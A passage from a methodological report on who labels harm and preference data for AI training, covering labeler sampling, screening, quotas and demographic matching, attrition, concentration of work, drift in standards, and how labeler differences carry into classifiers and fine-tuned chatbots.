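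The main weakness of such a small group is that it can leave out views many people hold. If a project drew six people at random from a population in which 20% held a certain view, there would be a 26% chance that none of the six held it. For a view held by 10%, the chance would be 53%. Six students from one university course are likely to miss more views, especially those that are common among older people or people without degrees.

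### Careless labelers and consistent dissenters

Projects that recruit openly need some screening. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Pew Research Center (2020) found that about 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus in online survey sources that anyone could join, compared with about 1% in panels recruited by random sampling of addresses. The bogus respondents also tended to choose positive answers, so their errors did not cancel out.

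In a later Pew experiment with an opt-in sample, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, a license almost nobody has.

A few careless labelers can badly distort the labels when harm is rare. Suppose 2% of attentive people would call a text harmful. If 5% of the pool picks "harmful" or "not harmful" at random, the rate rises to 4.4%, and more than half of the "harmful" labels come from people who may not have read the text.

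Ordinary attention checks miss many bogus respondents. One of Pew's checks told respondents to choose a particular answer if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus ones passed. Attention checks can also remove people whose attention lapsed because the material upset them.

Projects can learn more from the pattern of a labeler's disagreements than from their number. In a hypothetical example, two labelers each agree with the majority on 70 of 100 texts.

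| | Careless labeler | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on clear texts | 42 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Agrees on contested texts | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Agrees overall | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Gives the same answer when shown a text again | 58% | 95% |

A rule that removed everyone below 75% agreement would remove both careless labelers and dissenters. Careless labelers make mistakes on every subject and change their answers when they see the same item again. Dissenters agree with the majority about threats and obvious insults but disagree on particular subjects, and they give the same answers when asked again later.

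Besides checking consistency, the project needs to test labelers on some plainly harmful texts and some plainly safe ones, because someone who marks every text safe without reading it will be perfectly consistent.

Asking labelers for their reasons also helps. In *STAR*, a red-teaming project at Google, labelers wrote a few sentences to explain each rating, and Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found that some disagreements came from different readings of the instructions. One labeler thought that a story about violence against slaves described the violence without promoting it, while others counted fiction built on stereotypes as a violation. The remedy is to clarify the rule, because removing labelers on either side would hide the problem. Written reasons are less useful as proof of effort now that a labeler can get plausible ones from a chatbot.

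Enough labels per text also make it easier to recognize a real minority. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-ended requests unrelated to harm, collected 25 ratings for each item. If five of 25 people dissent on the same items, they probably have something in common. With three labels per text, a lone dissenter looks like someone who clicked the wrong button.

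Projects that remove outliers repeatedly should be especially careful, because they can eliminate a minority view without ever deciding that it is wrong. If 20 of 100 labelers share a minority view, and managers twice drop the ten people who agree least with the majority, the project could lose all 20 while every quality report shows agreement going up.

### Quotas and matching

Demographic filters can also widen a pool. A project can set a quota for each group, usually in proportion to its share of the target population. It can also match labelers to material, sending content about a group to labelers from that group.

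A quota balances only the traits it covers. For Pluralis, Parrish and colleagues used 12 raters in India, four each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, with two women and two men in each group. The raters judged whether responses suited local customs and religious values, and religious insensitivity was a more prominent source of risk in the Indian prompts than elsewhere. All eight Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu, so no Muslim or Christian helped judge what was insensitive in those languages.

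Quotas also give people a reason to lie about their demographics. Someone whose own group's quota is full can claim to belong to another group, so the smallest groups may contain the largest share of false members.

STAR is one of the best-documented uses of matching. Weidinger and colleagues had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Software wrote each attacker's instructions by combining a rule to break, a level of aggression and a type of use. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. Attackers chose their own topics, but assigning the target groups may have spread the attacks more evenly over those groups than letting attackers pick them.

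Two labelers then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For attacks on a demographic group, the labelers normally belonged to that group. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a third rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

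To test whether matching mattered, the researchers also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the conversations.

| Share of ratings that found a violation | Members of the targeted group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both | 45% | 39% |

The difference for hate speech is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for stereotypes could be. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders on both rules together, which conflicts with its tables.) Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more willing to accept a response with a disclaimer, but judged the chatbot more harshly when it didn't challenge a user's offensive remark.

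The study's design could explain part of the gap. Only 17% of these conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the two groups were mostly judging different conversations. The instructions for matched labelers also stated that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which may have encouraged them to find harm.

Matching made no statistically significant difference to how often attacks succeeded. People who attacked their own group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for outsiders.

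Goyal and colleagues tested a similar idea earlier, in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), using what they called specialized rater pools. They recruited three groups of raters in the United States: African American, LGBTQ, and those who identified as neither. All three groups rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned these identities. Raters' identity was a statistically significant factor in how toxic they found comments about identity.

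Quotas and matching can produce quite different labels. If a group targeted by hate speech makes up one-eighth of the population, STAR's figures imply that a pool with no members of the group would find violations in 41% of ratings, a pool with a proportional quota in about 42%, and a matched pool in 50%. The quota reflects the general population's judgment, in which the group has only a small share. Matching is the better choice if the goal is to learn whether the people a slur targets find it harmful.

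Having members of a targeted group label hate speech about that group means asking people to read hatred aimed at themselves, which some would refuse to do. It is also hard to recruit enough people for every combination of traits. STAR fell short of its recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, and 56% of its participants were women, while about 31% were men. Members of a group can also disagree with each other, and those who volunteer to judge hate speech may not be typical of the group.

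### When a project can't ask

Some projects can't choose labelers by demographic group. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could recognize sensitive speech about many groups, but state that they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria "for legal reasons". Instead, they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The question is ambiguous, because a gay applicant who knows the slurs for gay people but hates reading them could reasonably include that group or leave it out.

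Data-protection law can also restrict which demographic questions organizations ask labelers. In the European Union, organizations may process information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation only under limited exceptions, such as explicit consent. Consent means less when people think they will lose the job if they refuse.

Answering demographic questions may be dangerous in some countries. Where same-sex relationships are a crime, for example, a vendor's list of gay labelers could put everyone on it at risk. Small pools carry a milder risk, because a published table giving the religion and region of four raters can come close to identifying them.

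An anonymous survey after hiring avoids some of these difficulties, but many people don't answer. OpenAI heard from 19 of about 40 labelers. A survey of some of the Pluralis raters went to 107 contributors, and 34 replied. Because the answers are anonymous, a project can't connect them to anyone's labels, so it may learn that few of its labelers are over 55 but can't check whether those few judged harm differently.

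## Tracking who quits and who does most of the work

Suppose a project's labelers mark 46% of texts as harmful in the first month and 42% in the third, although the mix of texts hasn't changed. The stricter labelers may have quit, or they may be doing less of the work than their more lenient colleagues. Or the same people may be doing the same amount of work, but months of reading abuse have made them more tolerant of it. The final dataset looks the same in each case, but the project needs to know the cause to fix the problem. Shorter shifts, for example, won't restore the judgments of labelers who have already quit.

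### How many people quit, and who they are

People often abandon online tasks. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology experiments online and found that 30% to 50% of participants quit before finishing. The rate also depended on which version of an experiment people got, which produced some absurd results, such as people seeming to lose weight after imagining applying eyeliner. Collins explains in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that the comparison group wrote about aftershave, and that women, who weigh less on average, made up 43% of those who answered the eyeliner question but only 30% of those who answered the aftershave one.

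In another experiment, closer to labeling, the researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, told half of them to explain it in writing, and then asked for their position again. Nobody quit the group that had nothing to write, but 36% of the others did, and most of those who quit opposed gun control. Explaining a view therefore seemed to make people more favorable to gun control because its opponents had left. Asking labelers to explain their harm labels could drive out people with particular opinions in the same way, though projects have good reasons to ask. Anyone comparing two labeling forms or content warnings should report how many people quit each version.

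Surveys that return to the same people for years have better records of who leaves. *Annual Report on Trends in Panel Attrition in Understanding Society, 2026 Edition* (Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn, 2026) tracks a British survey that began in 2009. Its main sample lost 22% of its members by the second round of interviews. The losses then slowed to 4.1 percentage points in the fifth round and 1.4 points in the fifteenth, when about a third of the original members still took part. Some of the missing people had died or emigrated. Young adults, members of ethnic minorities, and people with low incomes or no qualifications were more likely to drop out. If labeling projects lose people similarly, much of the change in the pool will happen early, before those who leave have contributed many labels.

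A newer sample in the same survey lost 32% of its members after one round, about ten percentage points more than the original sample. But the extra losses were spread fairly evenly over most groups, so they did little to change the mix of people. High attrition, like low take-up, doesn't necessarily skew a project's labeler pool.

It is also hard to predict which way the labels will move, even when you know who is leaving. *The Politics of Survey Participation* (Thornton and Dejesus Lina, 2026) examined 22,112 Americans whom researchers interviewed before an election and tried to interview again afterwards. People who had planned not to vote made up 30% of those who dropped out, compared with 23% of those who stayed. Those who stayed were more interested in politics, but their opinions on policy were, if anything, slightly less extreme. A harm-labeling project might similarly keep the people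 who care most about online abuse without keeping the strictest labelers.

Some attrition may improve the data. In 2018, Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke studied 7,674 volunteers in online experiments and found that those who took part mainly out of boredom paid less attention and were more likely to drop out.

### Dropout among content moderators

Content moderators, who decide what social media platforms should remove, do the work most like harm labeling. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, they often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares red teamers with moderators and points out that red teamers also have to think up ways to produce disturbing material.

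Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employs the researchers. The researchers measured only 131 of them after 11 to 16 months in the job. The others may have quit, ignored the survey, or not yet worked there long enough, and the researchers could not tell which.

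The moderators answered questions about secondary traumatic stress, which is distress from other people's suffering, on a scale from 10 to 50.

| Average traumatic stress | First three months | After 11 to 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a measurement at that time | 21.10 (311 people) | 21.16 (131 people) |
| The 131 people with both measurements | 20.19 | 21.16 |

The 131 people who remained became about one point more stressed. The overall average stayed flat because the 180 missing people had started with higher stress, at about 21.8, and their absence offset almost all of that increase.

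All these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Savio and colleagues report no significant change in traumatic stress. They measured distress, not judgments of harm, so the missing moderators may not have been stricter than the rest. The figures are still a useful warning to a project that checks only its overall rate of harmful labels, because the effects of some people leaving and others changing can cancel out in that rate.

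### What selective quitting does to the labels

None of these studies compares the harm labels of people who quit with those of people who stayed, so we can only assume how much quitting affects the labels. In the earlier example, 52% of the population would call the joke harmful, but only 46.3% of the people who opt in would. Out of every 1,000 people, 80 sensitive people and 300 less sensitive ones opt in. Suppose half of the sensitive labelers and a fifth of the others then quit.

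| | Sensitive | Less sensitive | Share who would call the joke harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted in | 80 | 300 | 46.3% |
| Still working | 40 | 240 | 44.3% |

The pool is now 7.7 points below the population instead of 5.7. 26% of the labelers have quit, a smaller share than in Zhou and Fishbach's experiments.

People who quit also leave some labels behind. If they all stopped a quarter of the way through, the finished dataset would show a rate of 44.9%, because the sensitive labelers would have helped with the early texts. That average combines a rate of 46.3% before they quit with a rate of 44.3% afterward, so it hides the change in standards. If the project labeled threats first and jokes about religion later, different pools of labelers would have judged the two subjects, and the finished labels would not show it.

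A project could try to keep people from quitting. Collins reports that Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by telling people how important it was not to quit midway and having them write out a promise to answer open-ended questions. With disturbing material, such a promise could pressure people to continue when they should stop. It could also lead those who would have quit to decline at the start, in which case attrition would fall but the pool would be just as skewed.

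### When a few people supply most of the data

Even if nobody quits, some labelers will do far more than others. Anthropic's 2022 red team had 324 members, each free to take as many tasks as they wanted. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of them produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. That is roughly 620 attacks each, compared with an average of fewer than 30 for the rest.

Pay probably encouraged this. Most red teamers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations, so working faster earned them more per hour. Some reused a template, such as asking for a word that starts with a particular letter and insults a particular group, and changed the letter and the group each time. A busy worker with a template can add hundreds of similar attacks to a dataset.

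The researchers checked whether this concentration had affected their main results, which compared how easy different models were to attack. They fitted a multilevel model that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for the planned attack's harmfulness and the worker's platform, and the main results held. This was a good check of those comparisons, but it could not show whether the attack topics, or the judgments that trained the reward model, would have been different with another 50 people.

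A demographic survey doesn't help much in showing who wrote most of the data either. Of the 324 red teamers, 115 answered it, and about two-thirds of those had a college degree, compared with about a third of the US population. The survey describes the people in the pool, but it counted each person once regardless of how many attacks they wrote, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not link the answers to the attacks.

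One labeler can influence a large share of a dataset. HateXplain contains 20,148 posts that three people each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, found that one of its 253 labelers had contributed to the final label of 5,730 posts, about 28% of the total. When three people vote yes or no on a text, each person's vote decides the result only if the other two disagree. This happens half the time on texts that split opinion evenly, but only about 10% of the time on texts that 95% of people would flag. A busy labeler with unusual views can therefore affect many contested labels but few obvious ones.

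### The effective number of labelers

The number of people who worked on a dataset says little about how many people's judgment it reflects. A better measure is the effective number of labelers:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of each labeler's squared share of the work)

If four people each supply a quarter of the labels, the squared shares add up to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If one of them supplies 70% and the others 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9.

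Ganguli and colleagues don't give every worker's exact share in the text, but their rounded figures are enough for an estimate. If the busiest 50 workers made 80% of the attacks in equal shares, and the other 274 made the remaining 20% in equal shares, then each of the 50 made 1.6%. The squared shares of those 50 add up to 0.0128, and those of the other 274 add up to 0.00015. The effective number of workers is therefore 1 ÷ 0.01295, or about 77.

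| How 324 people divide the work | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Everyone does the same amount | 324 |
| 50 people share 80% equally, and 274 share 20% equally | 77 |
| The same, but one of the 50 does 10% of all the work | 50 |

The true figure must be below 77, or below whatever the exact totals would give, because the 50 busiest people did not all do the same amount of work. Any inequality within the two groups raises the sum of squares, which lowers the figure.

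The effective number shows how much the result depends on which labelers happened to join. Suppose labelers' rates of calling texts harmful have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 324 equally busy labelers drawn at random, the pool's average would typically be off by 15 ÷ √324, or 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 points for an effective number of 77. A project should also calculate the number separately for each language and type of harm, since a dataset with an overall effective number of 77 could still rely on two or three people to label its Tamil texts.

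A high effective number doesn't rule out selection bias, and unequal work can change the bias if the busiest people judge differently from the rest. In the joke example, if each of the 240 less sensitive people still working does twice as much as each of the 40 sensitive ones, the sensitive group supplies only 8% of the labels. The rate then falls again, from 44.3% to 42.3%, even though nobody else has quit or changed their mind.

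### When the people who stay change

Labelers' standards can also drift during the work. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2024), in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language and were less likely to flag tweets that came later. The cause is still unknown because the experiment could not separate the possible mechanisms (Eckman and colleagues, 2024).

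One possibility is that labelers get tired and take shortcuts. Another is a contrast effect, where an ordinary insult seems mild after a very hateful post, though Eckman and colleagues call the evidence for this effect in labeling preliminary. Labelers may also become more accurate with practice, in which case their later labels would be better.

Survey research suggests that labelers may also appear to become more tolerant because they have learned that "safe" is quicker. When a "yes" leads to additional questions, some survey respondents learn to say "no" to finish sooner. Harm-labeling forms often work the same way, with a "harmful" label opening questions about the type of harm and its target.

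Repeated exposure might also make people less sensitive to hateful language. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two national surveys in which people who saw more hate speech tended to be less sensitive to it. In a small experiment, people who had read hateful comments were less sensitive afterwards than a control group. These findings are direct evidence of desensitization, but the participants were not labelers. In the co-design study by Qian and colleagues, some workers said they had grown used to harmful material, but the study did not compare their labels over time.

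People's lives outside the job change too, so a project that asked about labelers' politics when it hired them may be working from outdated answers. SSRS's *Panels They Are a-Changin’* describes an American survey panel of about 50,000 people. Within a year, 42% of them changed their answer about how often they talked to their neighbors. People who reported a new level of education also reported a different political ideology 40% of the time. The panel's overall balance between the parties can stay stable while individuals move in both directions. SSRS refreshes its own records every year.

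### Auditing the state that labelers are in

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers under prolonged strain may start to prefer chatbot replies that immediately comfort and validate the user over replies that ask questions or suggest other help. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If many labelers work under similar strain, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shift.

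Suppose 20% of comparisons come from people under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall preference for that reply rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, so a 50–50 split becomes 53–47.

Shared conditions would also make a large workforce's labels less informative than its size suggests. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and the judgments of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels would be about as informative as those of 48 independent people. Any loss from unequal workloads would be additional.

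These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels. They rely mostly on the strain that content moderators report. Their planned pilot study would analyze public models' replies, so it could test their measures of a comforting style but not whether tired or distressed labelers caused that style.

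The suggested audit is useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. A project can rarely observe a labeler's state, but it can calculate how much of their recent work was disturbing, how long the session has lasted and how long their last break was. If disturbing material within the job is the cause, preferences should shift during a session as more of it appears. If strain carries over from another job, such as moderation for the same vendor, the shift should instead follow the labeler's assignment history. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions.

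Most of the records needed for such a test are available only to the companies and their vendors. Public datasets often include the time of each judgment, but they don't reliably identify who made it and usually leave out what that person had seen before.

### What to record

Most of this information costs little to collect while the work is under way, but a project usually can't reconstruct it afterwards.

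| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A code that stays with each labeler | How much each person did, and whether their judgments changed |
| Start and stop dates | Whether the pool changed before or after the labels did |
| Who ended the work, and why | Whether people left because of distress, boredom, pay or dismissal |
| Every item shown, in order, including skips | Order effects, recent exposure and avoidance of particular subjects |
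| Time of each label | Long sessions, missed breaks and rushed work |
| Version of the form and instructions | Changes that affected everyone on the same day |
| Labels for repeated items | Whether a person's standards changed |

The software should collect these records automatically. Anthropic planned to send its reviewers a well-being survey after every ten tasks to track the work's effects over time. But staff sent it by hand through a chat channel, and Ganguli and colleagues report that this made the responses more sporadic. The reasons labelers give for leaving need particular care, because people may not admit to distress if they hope for more work from the same vendor. Detailed timing data can also feel like surveillance, so labelers should know what the project records and who can see it.

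Showing each labeler the texts in a different random order also helps. It keeps order effects from always affecting the same texts, though it doesn't prevent them. Random order conflicts with active learning, in which software chooses the next text by how much it would teach the model.

### Using repeated items to find the cause

To tell whether a shift in labels comes from people changing their judgments or from a change in who is labeling, a project can give everyone the same set of texts in their first session and again later, mixed in with ordinary work. The set needs some contested texts, because nearly everyone will keep flagging the obvious threats. Some time must also pass between showings. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, three team members waited at least a week before relabeling their own samples.

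Suppose that 100 people label such a set in the first month and 70 of them are still working in the third.

| Share of texts called harmful | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 who left | 51% | – |
| The 70 who stayed | 44% | 40% |
| Everyone present | 46% | 40% |

The average has fallen six points. Two come from people leaving, since the 70 who stayed already averaged 44% in the first month. The other four come from changes in the people who stayed.

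These averages count each person once. Weighting each person by how much work they do that month might lower the third-month average from 40% to 38%. If everyone did the same amount of work in the first month, unequal work would account for another two points.

Comparing veterans with new labelers can help explain why the veterans' labeling changed. If people who join in the third month call 46% of the same texts harmful, the likely cause is the veterans' experience on the job. If the newcomers also call 40% harmful, the project should first look for something that affected everyone, such as a new version of the instructions. The comparison works only if the newcomers arrived through the same channels and passed the same tests as the original group.

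Labelers will also change some answers at random, so one changed answer on one text is weak evidence that a person's views have shifted. Changes in the same direction across many texts are stronger evidence. Repeated items can't show how the 30 people who left would have judged the texts in the third month, but the project has their answers from the first month. It has no answers from people who declined before starting.

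## Testing whether labelers' views reach the trained model

A skewed labeler pool causes practical harm only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Differences between labelers can shrink or grow when developers combine the labels, when they fit a classifier or reward model to the combined labels, and when they use the reward model to train a chatbot.

### How a small difference can grow

In the earlier joke example, 52% of the population would call the joke harmful, but only 46.3% of the pool would. Suppose a chatbot can answer a request with this joke or with a tamer one. People who find the first joke harmful prefer the tamer one, and everyone else prefers the first. So 48% of the population and 54% of the pool prefer the first joke. Before training, the chatbot tells each joke half the time.

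A reward model that fitted these preferences perfectly would score the harsher joke 0.08 below the tamer one if it learned from the population, and 0.15 above it if it learned from the pool. Reinforcement learning then moves the chatbot toward the joke with the higher score, usually with a penalty for straying from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the fully trained chatbot's odds of telling the harsher joke are

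starting odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

| | Population's labels | Pool's labels |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the harsher joke | 48% | 54% |
| Chatbot tells it, strong penalty (β = 1) | 48% | 54% |
| Chatbot tells it, weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 31% | 81% |
| Chatbot sends the best-scoring of 16 drafts | Almost never | Almost always |

The chatbot reproduces the split of opinion among its labelers under the strong penalty, but under the weak one, a 6-point difference between labelers becomes a 50-point difference in the chatbot's behavior.

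Real reward models are much less accurate than this. The model's error on any one joke could easily exceed 0.15 and hide the effect. A reward model can more easily learn a preference that is consistent across thousands of comparisons, so amplification is more likely for a general tolerance of insults than for opinions about one joke.

### What voting and scoring remove

A minority's judgment can be lost before it reaches the trained model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models usually learn to predict the majority label, that developers usually drop contested items or give them less weight, and that the final score doesn't show whether labelers disagreed. If half the labelers love a reply and half find it appalling, it can get the same score as a reply nobody cares about.

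The same paper argues that many labels express no real preference. If that is true of the contested items, dropping them mostly removes guesses. A developer could check this by giving labelers the same items more than once.

Voting can also overrule some groups more often than others. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains about 45,000 texts with majority-vote labels for offensiveness. Arhin and colleagues calculated how often each racial group's labels differed from the final label.

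| Labelers | Share of all labels | Opposed the final label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 14.3% |
| Asian | 5% | 14.6% |
| Black | 4% | 17.4% |
| Other | 3% | 3% |
| No answer | 1% | 23.3% |
| Native | 0.4% | 7.5% |

(The paper's text describes the 17.4% as the share of Black labelers who opposed a final label at least once. The table's version is more plausible, because people labeled hundreds of texts each on average and nearly all of them must have lost a vote at some point.)

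Black labelers were outvoted more often than White labelers, so majority voting discarded more of their judgments. The gap in opinion could be larger than these five points suggest. If 40% of White labelers and 60% of Black labelers would flag a contested text, then on a panel with two White colleagues, a Black labeler would be outvoted 28% of the time and a White labeler 24% of the time, so a 20-point gap in judgment would produce only a 4-point gap in how often each is outvoted.

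But the same figures could arise without any difference of opinion if Black labelers happened to get more of the contested texts. Only 307 people labeled the dataset, and perhaps only a dozen or so were Black, so one or two unusual people could have moved their rate. Native labelers and those who chose "other" disagreed with the final label less often than White labelers did, so belonging to a small group doesn't always mean being outvoted more often. The rates also don't show whether Black labelers wanted more texts flagged or fewer. Arhin and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, so their evidence covers only how the labels were combined.

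### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

To test whether a difference between two groups of labelers carries over to the trained model, researchers can train the same kind of model on each group's labels and compare the results. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) did this in *Like trainer, like bot?* with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. About ten crowdworkers had rated each comment for toxicity. The researchers trained ten simple word-counting classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix.

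Whether men or women labeled the training data made almost no difference to how many toxic comments the classifiers caught. Tested against men's ratings, classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of toxic comments and those trained on women's labels caught 47%. Tested against women's ratings, they caught 42% and 43%. The choice of test ratings therefore had about four times as much effect as the choice of training labels. Women also agreed with one another a little less than men did, which may have made their ratings harder to predict.

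In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) used a more capable language model and looked at more traits. Their data were Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks. For each trait, they chose comments with at least six labels from each of two groups, so both groups had judged the same texts. They trained 20 classifiers per group and tested them all on a mixture of labels from both groups.

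| Trait | Average F1 score by group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men 0.829, women 0.838 | 0.83 |
| First language | English 0.816, other 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Age | Under 30 0.863, over 30 0.883 | 0.00000001 |
| Education | High school or less 0.873, more 0.839 | 0.0000001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large between two sets of classifiers if the group had no effect. Gender again had no detectable effect, but the other three traits had one.

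Several classifiers predicted their own group's labels less well than classifiers trained on another group's labels did, which we wouldn't expect if each had learned its own group's view of what an attack is. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better (0.818) than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels did (0.786). Classifiers trained on less educated labelers' labels predicted both education groups' labels better than those trained on more educated labelers' labels. Some of the difference may therefore come from how consistently each group labeled, or how readily it flagged attacks, rather than from different ideas about what an attack is. The tiny p-values come from retraining classifiers on the same comments, so they are weaker evidence that new comments or new labelers would give the same result.

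*How Does the Crowd Impact the Model?* (Perikleous, Kafkalias and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for teaching how labelers affect a model. Users pick a photograph of a face and see how models trained on labels from men, women, or Black, Asian, White or Latino crowdworkers judge the person's gender, race, attractiveness and trustworthiness. It is a good classroom demonstration, but it doesn't involve harm labels, and the paper reports no measure of how much the models differ. Each photograph had at most four labels and only 6% of the 388 workers were Latino, so some of the models probably learned from very little data.

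Similar average ratings can hide large disagreements about individual comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, the study of specialized rater pools, Goyal and colleagues also trained one model per pool on 25,500 news comments. On average, the pools' ratings barely differed. The odds of a control rater giving a comment a higher toxicity rating were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater, and the difference between the control and African American pools could have been chance. Yet for 12.5% of comments, the average ratings from the LGBTQ and control pools were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and neither pool was consistently higher. Some of these gaps must be noise, since each pool gave only five ratings per comment. But 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with 49% of those with no gap.

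The trained models differed in the same places. One commenter supported gay rights and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The control pool's model gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.52, and the LGBTQ pool's model gave it 0.12. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 would have blocked this supportive comment if it used the control pool's model. The same filter would have allowed a comment mocking the length of the abbreviation "LGBTQ", which the control pool's model scored at 0.34 and the LGBTQ pool's model at 0.66. Goyal and colleagues picked these comments because the models' scores differed so much, so the examples show what kind of difference can occur but not how common it is.

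Different models looked best on different tests. The next table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a test of hate speech detectors | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| News comments with ordinary crowd labels | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

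The LGBTQ pool's model was the best of the three on one test and the worst on the other, which used news comments. An ordinary crowd labeled those comments, so the poor result doesn't prove that the model was less accurate. There was only one model per pool, so chance in training may also explain some of the variation.

Average scores also barely moved in Ferrao and colleagues' relabeling of borderline prompts and in Eckman and colleagues' simulation of strict and lenient labelers.

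Other studies examine labelers' beliefs instead of their demographics. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) found that labelers' attitudes affected how well classifiers could predict their labels, and that including a short description of those attitudes could improve the predictions. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) concludes that classifiers also learn labelers' stereotypes about marginalized groups. If most people in a pool share a stereotype, balancing the pool won't remove it.

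### Fine-tuning chatbots on one group's ratings

The experiments so far concern classifiers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelers' views also reach a chatbot's replies. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored chatbot had written the replies, sometimes after being told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

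According to the paper's summary, men rated the replies "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds. After adjusting for age, politics, ethnicity and country, a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.821 times a woman's. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would, and if 20% of women agreed, 17% of men would. The gap is therefore at most about five percentage points.

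The figures for emotional awareness are also odds. They were 44% higher for Black raters than for White raters and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. If agreement started at 50%, these differences would raise it to 59% and 56%, respectively. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics, ethnicity, age or country. Seven of the 70 comparisons of this kind in the supplement were significant, whereas three or four would be expected to look significant by chance alone.

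Next, the researchers fine-tuned seven uncensored open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of replies, without a reward model, to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, and each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 1.

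| Ratings used in training | Quality | Difference in the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant and in the direction the ratings would predict. For example, men had found the replies less toxic, and the models trained on men's ratings wrote more toxic replies. The effects were also limited to the quality being rated; training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

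Labelers' views did reach the models, but the effect was modest. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the choice between men's and women's ratings made about a seventh as much difference. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but these results show no sign that a small difference between people became a large one between models, as it did in the joke example.

Several features of the design limit what follows from these numbers.

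- The seven models all learned from the same participants. The statistical tests mainly show that another model would probably respond to these ratings in the same way, and say much less about another sample of men and women.
- People in the same group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the other groups it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. With so much variation, a few different recruits could change a group's average.
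- The groups may have differed in other ways. The Black and White raters, for instance, had equal numbers of ratings but not necessarily the same mix of countries or ages.
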